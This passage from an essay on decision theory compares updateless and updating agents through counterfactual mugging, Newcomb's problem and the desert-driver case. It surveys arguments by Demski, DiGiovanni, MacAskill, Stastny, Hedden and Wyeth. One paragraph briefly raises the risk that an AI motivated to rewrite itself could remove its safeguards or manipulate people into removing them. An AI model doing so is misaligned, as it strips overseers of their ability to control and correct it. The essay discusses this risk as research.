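| Dare | Dare | Both dare with probability 5/12; otherwise both swerve | −2, −2 on average |
| Dare | Swerve | Jonas concedes and Priya pays him 3 | 5, 3 |
| Swerve | Dare | Jonas concedes and Priya pays him 5 | 3, 5 |
| Swerve | Swerve | Jonas concedes and Priya pays him 4 | 4, 4 |

Each number is halfway between the original payoff and 5. As before, writing "dare" is the better choice only if the chance that the other player writes "swerve" is above 5/6, so the contract gives neither player a reason to be more or less aggressive. They should write down whatever they would have done without it. They don't have to agree on what that is, so Priya and Jonas can both sign even if each expects to win. In tests on randomly generated games, allowing payments made such improvements possible much more often.

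The players need to sign the contract before either has thrown away a steering wheel, and they need a reliable way to enforce it. They may also worry that having a contract will change how the other side bargains. DiGiovanni raises this worry about a different scheme, proposed by Yudkowsky, in which two sides with clashing demands move step by step to outcomes slightly worse for both until they meet. An aggressive AI might refuse to take part because it expects the other side to demand more once conflict is less harmful. The other side could promise not to demand more, but to make the promise credible it would have to show what it would have demanded if the aggressive AI had stayed out.

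## Which standpoint is more basic

Priya and Jonas can each choose the best policy by their own prior and still crash, so nobody can defend choosing by policy on the grounds that it always turns out well. Its supporters rely instead on arguments meant to hold in every case, but people who judge each act from the located standpoint have such arguments too.

### Would an agent that updates keep updating?

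One argument for policies appeals to reflective consistency:

1. An agent that updates, and expects to meet predictors like Clara's, would by its own standards rewrite itself so that it stopped updating in such cases.
2. A sound theory of choice doesn't advise its followers to abandon it.
3. Therefore no theory that always has agents update is sound.

Opponents usually accept that the agent would rewrite itself, but deny that this counts against its theory. In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni agrees that it may be reasonable to convince oneself beforehand that updating is a mistake. But a standard for judging choices can be correct even if people meet it more often when they don't believe in it. Similarly, a patient may recover faster if she overestimates her chances, but her estimate is still inaccurate.

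People who build AI systems have a reason to want reflective consistency whether or not it is a good test of which theory is true. Demski and colleagues want an AI's safeguards to last, and an AI with a motive to change itself might remove them or manipulate people into removing them.

The argument also gives Clara less reason to pay than it seems to. In 2010 Benja Fallenstein held that self-modification was the correct justification for updateless decision theory (UDT). If the toss took place a million years before Clara was born, and the predictor would have given the world a green sky after heads, then everyone who has ever lived could work out from the blue sky that paying gains nothing. Nobody would ever have had a reason to become a person who pays in this game, so Fallenstein accepted the awkward conclusion that Clara shouldn't pay either.

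Fallenstein later changed sides. If the sky had been green, the predictor would have based its reward on what people who see a blue sky would decide. Those people would have been only hypothetical, but as sure of their own existence as Clara is. Since real and hypothetical people reason in the same way, Fallenstein came to think that both should pay. This argument compares rules by their results across real and hypothetical situations, so someone who judges acts from the located standpoint has no reason to accept it. It is no longer an argument about self-modification, because it doesn't depend on what any earlier agent would have wanted to become.

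Fallenstein was also influenced by a case in which updating seems to give an agent absurd powers. A predictor wakes Greta in the year 2100 and hands her a button that costs her $100 to press (the penalty in the original example was much worse). Humanity has either flourished or nearly died out, and the two were equally likely beforehand. The predictor gives her the button only if it expects her to press it, in the case where humanity flourished, or only if it expects her not to, in the case where humanity nearly died out.

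An evidential theorist who holds the button reasons that if she presses it, humanity has almost certainly flourished, so she presses it. But a policy of pressing doesn't help humanity, which has an even chance of having flourished whatever her policy is, and it costs her $50 on average. A causal theorist also updates, but she doesn't press the button because pressing it can't change what happened. So Greta's case is a good argument against combining updating with evidential reasoning, but not against updating in general.

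### Decisions that share a purpose

Demski's argument of 2026 doesn't require the agent to rewrite itself:

1. An agent is a collection of decisions that serve a common purpose.
2. Good advice serves the purposes of whoever receives it, so advice to an agent shouldn't set its decisions against one another.
3. The advice to update sometimes does set them against one another.
4. Therefore it is sometimes bad advice.

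Demski supports his picture of an agent with examples from biology. A shark's skin helps it glide through the water and a chinchilla's teeth suit the grass it eats. With some exceptions, the parts of an animal don't work against each other.

Suppose a lawyer is crossing the desert when Ruth's car breaks down. For $200, he will draw up a contract that forces her to pay the driver. If Ruth updates, she needs the contract to get her ride, so she buys it and ends up $1,200 poorer. If she had been someone who would pay the driver anyway, she would have lost only $1,000, which is better by both the preferences she has in the desert and those she has in town. By one of Demski's tentative tests, an agent is in conflict with itself if some other way of deciding would be better from the point of view of every decision it makes.

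Joe Carlsmith asked a similar question about a traveller who could arrange for a bomb to blow off her arm if she didn't pay. Why not skip the expense of the bomb and simply pay? DiGiovanni responds by imagining that Ruth's mother, who values Ruth's life as much as Ruth does, finds Ruth and the driver in town. The driver, who is frail and harmless, demands that the mother burn $5. She has no reason to do it. DiGiovanni thinks Ruth is in the same position once she reaches town, because she too is a different decision-maker from the Ruth who needed the ride.

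But the driver never considered what Ruth's mother would do. If he had given Ruth a lift only because he foresaw that her mother would burn the money, it would be as hard to say whether the mother should burn it as whether Ruth should pay. The story therefore appeals mainly to people who already reject Demski's account of what an agent is.

Others can accept that account and still doubt that the decisions in a given case share a purpose. Clara's decision on tails serves a purpose she would have on heads only if she still cares about money in a world that didn't happen. Demski allows for this by treating her preference as moral uncertainty, as he did in geometric UDT, so refusing to pay needn't involve any conflict. At the extremes, an agent updates completely if every fact it learns is a fact about what matters, and chooses by its prior if its values are settled from the start. Demski hasn't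 worked out the details, but the argument clearly gives Ruth more reason to pay than Clara, because Ruth's ride and her bill belong to the same world.

### Judging a way of deciding by its results

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) judge a decision theory by how much utility its followers get. They argue that anyone, whatever theory they hold, should be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows functional decision theory (FDT), because its followers get more of what they want. It would be strange if loving parents had to keep the correct theory from their children.

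MacAskill has some sympathy with this standard, but complains in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that Yudkowsky and Soares apply it in several ways. Sometimes they consider the utility an agent gets over its life, and sometimes its average utility if it faced one dilemma repeatedly. Elsewhere they limit the comparison to "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour. MacAskill objects that they can't define this class precisely. He adds that if people burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would want his daughter to follow any other theory. He would recommend none of the theories for an ordinary life, because no human brain could do the calculations and people do better with rules of thumb.

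MacAskill's most important reply concerns what the parent knows. Suppose the daughter will face boxes that a long-dead predictor filled. If MacAskill didn't know what was in them, he would hope that she followed evidential decision theory or FDT. If he knew and she didn't, he would hope that she followed causal decision theory, because she would then take all the boxes. He wants the same thing for her in both cases, but the theory he hopes she follows depends on what he knows. The argument from the daughter therefore can't show which theory is correct until we decide how much the parent should know.

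Demski removes the vagueness by measuring results with the problem's prior. Choosing policies by the prior does best on that measure. But someone who doubts that the prior is the right standpoint has no reason to accept the measure. DiGiovanni asks why anyone should define winning from a perspective other than the agent's own.

### Four reasons for acting like an updateless agent

People who would pay Clara's predictor don't all have the same reason. In *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT*, Stastny (2023) asks what could persuade someone who didn't start out as an updateless agent to act like one. Roughly, she would have to do something that is bad from her current standpoint.

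An agent who accepts some theory X that updates can foresee that she will later act in ways she would now like to prevent. She might therefore resolve to act later as she would now want to commit herself to act. Stastny calls the resulting theory "Son of X". It depends on what she believed when she made the resolution and on which commitments X recommended, so the "son" of causal decision theory differs from the "son" of evidential decision theory.

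Or she might care about what would have happened if the coin had landed heads, perhaps because she thinks there is a real world where it did. In that case she pays to get something she wants, not because of any commitment.

She might also suspect that she is a simulation the predictor is running to see what the real Clara would do. In that case, paying may win the real Clara $10,000. Stastny notes a difficulty with this, because if the coin toss is simulated, the predictor has told her something false, and the problem stipulates that it never lies.

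Finally, she might adopt UDT because she has rejected everything else. Stastny thinks most of the case for UDT rests on this, specifically on the trouble updating theories have with self-locating beliefs, where agents like the evidential thirder accept Dutch books. A commenter replied that nobody can form credences without answering how likely they were to exist and see what they see. The commenter is right about credences, but an agent that chooses policies by its prior doesn't have to act on that answer.

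The four reasons have different implications for the digit of pi. Suppose Clara has known since childhood that the digit is even. She has never had a chance to make a useful commitment about it. She can't care about a real world where it is odd, since there isn't one, although there may be worlds where a predictor bet on the opposite parity. Stastny thinks that even the first three reasons together would probably not lead a person to set aside mathematical facts she had always known. Someone who accepts UDT outright might set them aside, but then she has to choose a prior and decide how much mathematics to leave out of it, and UDT doesn't specify either.

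### Choosing from where one stands

The simplest argument for the located standpoint is that people can choose only among the options they have. Clara can pay or refuse, but she can't choose what the predictor does on heads, because the toss is over. If she should rank her options by what she now knows about their results, she should refuse.

Supporters of FDT think she is choosing more than this. Soares (2022), in *Notes on "Can you control the past"*, agrees that he, as a whole person, can't control the past. But he thinks his decision procedure can run in many places, including inside a predictor, and that it controls the future of each place where it runs. In Newcomb's problem, the box is full because the procedure takes one box. Soares finds it a bit weird to say that the box is full because of him, since he is a person running one instance of the procedure and the predictor looked at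 a different instance.

This may show that Clara's choice determines more than she thought, but it doesn't show that she should care about all of it. She can accept that her procedure determines what the predictor would have paid on heads, and still refuse to pay because the coin landed tails. A reader of DiGiovanni's essay describes an agent like this, which counts the effects of its procedure wherever that procedure runs, but only in worlds that fit what it now knows. It takes one box in Newcomb's original problem, takes both when the boxes are transparent, and refuses to pay Clara's predictor.

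DiGiovanni also considers the reply that Nora, looking at a full box, is choosing a policy for transparent boxes rather than an act, and that leaving the small box is the policy that earns the most. DiGiovanni answers that it earns the most only by the credences of someone who doesn't know what is in the boxes. Nora does know, so the reply assumes that she should set her knowledge aside, which is the point in dispute.

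### Standpoints that nobody held

Another argument is that Clara heard about the game only after the toss, so she never considered it beforehand or resolved to pay. If the only reason to follow an earlier standpoint is that one once held it and committed to it, Clara is free to refuse. Beauty was awake on the Sunday before her experiment, but some problems involve people who did not exist before the experiment began. DiGiovanni remarks that nobody floated around in a void before learning whether they would exist.

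Supporters of judging policies say that the earlier standpoint's authority doesn't depend on anyone having held it. For Meacham, the credences that matter are those a person ought to have without any evidence, even if she never had them. Armstrong argued that Beauty would have no reason to pay to recover her memories of Sunday before deciding about the coupon, so it shouldn't matter whether there was a Sunday.

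A commenter on Stastny's essay suggests treating the matter as a negotiation among three people: one who knows that a digit is odd, a hypothetical one who knows that it is even, and one who doesn't know. The person who doesn't know has to take both of the others seriously. If the person who knows it is odd takes the ignorant person seriously, she also has an indirect reason to deal with the one who knows it is even. This explains how a standpoint that nobody held could matter to her, but only if she already has a reason to bargain with an ignorant person who may never have existed.

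In *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, DiGiovanni admits to being unable to call people wrong if their most basic principle is that choices ought to be ex ante optimal. DiGiovanni objects that Dutch-book arguments are meant to prove this principle but assume it.

### Losses spread over several selves

In 2015 the philosopher Brian Hedden defended time-slice rationality, the view on which last year's commitment has no authority over Ruth at the cash machine. He also held that, for questions of rationality, beliefs about one's own attitudes at other times work in the same way as beliefs about other people's attitudes. This leads to an argument about losses like Beauty's:

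1. Several people can each choose rationally and together bring about a result that is worse for all of them.
2. When we judge whether someone is rational, her successive selves are related to one another as different people are.
3. Therefore a loss that her successive selves bring about together doesn't show that any of them was irrational.

Defenders of the comparison with different people usually argue that rationality should give a person guidance she can use. Doody points out that the advice "buy the winning lottery ticket" would make anyone who followed it rich but is useless because nobody knows which ticket will win. "Follow the plan you made yesterday" is equally useless to someone who has forgotten the plan. "Follow the plan you now believe you made yesterday" is usable, but it concerns only what she believes today.

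Doody also describes two game shows which suggest that losing out over time isn't what makes behaviour seem irrational. In both, a contestant puts a $50 voucher in one of two boxes and then takes one box home. In the first show, she slightly prefers the beach holiday in box B to the skiing holiday in box A, so she puts the voucher in B. That is sensible as long as she doesn't think she will probably change her mind. Then she starts thinking about the slopes and takes A, without the voucher. In the second show, the contestant puts the voucher in the box that has a five-in-six chance of containing the holiday she wants, learns that the holiday is in the other box, and takes that one. Both contestants miss out on $50 after choices that made sense at the time, but only the first seems foolish.

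Critics can reply that strangers usually harm one another because they want different things, whereas Ruth in the desert and Ruth in town want the same things for the same woman. DiGiovanni agrees that successive selves mostly share their values, but adds that they have different evidence and that no self's evidence has authority over the rest. Psy-Kosh's ten fundraisers show why shared values don't resolve the dispute. They all want the charity to get as much as possible, but if they are evidential theorists, each decider has evidence that seems to favour abandoning the better plan. Those who agree with Demski will say that good advice would have kept them to the plan, while those who agree with Hedden will say that the deciders were rational and the group was unlucky in how it had to decide.

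Hedden thinks the Dutch-book argument begs the question, because it assumes that what can happen to a group of rational people can't happen to the successive selves of one rational person. His opponents can reply that his comparison between the two also begs the question. If something is an agent because its decisions share a purpose, it is not like a group of strangers, and Hedden needs a further reason to treat it like one.

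A time-slice rational agent can still bind herself. DiGiovanni thinks that Ruth ought to bind her later self if she can, but suspects that people overestimate how often an intention is enough to do so. Someone who works up the willpower to go to the gym has reasons to exercise once she is there, since she has already made the trip and still wants to be fit. If she promises to keep a friend's secret, her conscience will probably make her want to keep it. But DiGiovanni finds it hard to imagine Nora resolving to leave the small box and then feeling worse for having taken it. If she could still have taken it, her intention didn't bind her, and by leaving it she gives up $1,000 without having gained anything from being bound.

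### Two questions or one?

MacAskill tries to accommodate both sides by distinguishing a *criterion of rightness*, which determines whether something is right, from a *decision procedure*, which people use to choose. In chess, the winner is the player who gives checkmate, but players do better by following rules such as "don't bring your queen out too early" than by thinking only about checkmate. On his view, a theory such as causal decision theory can assess anything, including acts and characters, and the right one of each kind is the one with the highest expected utility. Defecting in a prisoner's dilemma may then be the right act, even if it is right to be the sort of person who cooperates. Parfit called this "rational irrationality", but MacAskill doesn't, because the irrational act comes from a rational disposition and no single thing is both rational and irrational.

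According to Demski, Daniel Herrmann holds a similar view. UDT evaluates policies by the standard that evidential decision theory uses for acts, so the two naturally give different answers.

Cole Wyeth's *Action theory is not policy theory is not agent theory* distinguishes three questions. Action theory is about which act is best, treating the chooser as separate from the rest of the world. This works well for gambling or playing Go. Policy theory is about which policy is best when others may be able to read it, as Ruth's driver can. Agent theory is about what to build, given that an agent is a physical part of the world. As Wyeth explains in a sequel, *What makes a theory of intelligence useful*, it also takes into account how much computing the agent can do. The best thing to build might not be intelligent; it might be a boat, for example, if a flood is coming.

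Wyeth considers agent theory the most fundamental of the three but also the least developed, and thinks people usually do best with action theory because they can't redesign their own brains. Wyeth's answer to Newcomb's problem depends on which theory is used. As a person facing the choice, Wyeth would take one box because there seems to be a 50 per cent chance of being in the predictor's simulation, but would take both if certain of not being in one. Wyeth thinks someone designing an agent for a world full of such predictors should make it take one box.

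This compromise favors judging actions over judging policies. At the cash machine, Ruth is deciding whether to hand over $1,000, not choosing a character or designing an agent, and on MacAskill's view she should keep the money. A supporter of policies who accepts his distinction can still praise people who pay, but has to give up the claim that Ruth should pay.

Demski rejects the truce, partly because he thinks a decision problem has to specify how agents get into it. If it does, one can directly compare the average results of procedures that update and those that don't. David Lewis, one of the founders of causal decision theory, wanted a theory that could advise people who are somewhat mistaken about themselves. Demski answers that an adviser may have to accept people's flaws, but a designer doesn't build flaws in on purpose.

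His other objection is that the truce gives one agent conflicting advice. It tells Ruth in the desert to become someone who pays and Ruth in town not to pay. MacAskill can answer that we can consistently approve of a disposition and disapprove of an act that comes from it. A woman who always stops at red lights has a good habit, even if it sometimes makes her wait for nothing on an empty road. But she can keep her habit and still drive through a red light once without anyone having foreseen it. Ruth can't make a similar exception if the driver is good at predicting what she will do, because if she is going to follow MacAskill's advice in town, the driver will probably leave her in the desert.

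### Hearing about the game after the toss

Clara first hears of the predictor when the coin has already landed tails. The positions give her the following advice.

| Position | Advice to Clara |
|---|---|
| Choose policies by a prior that leaves the toss open | Pay |
| Reflective consistency alone | Refuse, unless an earlier general commitment covers this game |
| Demski's shared purpose | Pay if money on heads matters to her; she may refuse if only the actual world's money does |
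| Doubt about being a simulation | Pay if the doubt is strong enough and she cares about the real Clara |
| Time-slice rationality, if she is sure she is real and cares only about the actual world | Refuse |
| MacAskill's distinction, applied with causal decision theory | Refuse, though it may be better to be someone who pays |
| Wyeth's three questions | Refuse as the best act; pay as part of the best policy |

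Suppose Clara has a twin in the same position, with the same evidence and aims. Last year the twin made the commitment that Schmied recommends and describes as cooperating with one's past self. Clara, who had never heard of it, did not. If commitment is the only reason to pay, the twin should pay and Clara should refuse. Someone who chooses by the prior tells both to pay, because what they did last year doesn't affect which policy is best. DiGiovanni would ask whether the twin can still refuse. If she can, she should keep her $100, and if she can't, she made her decision last year.
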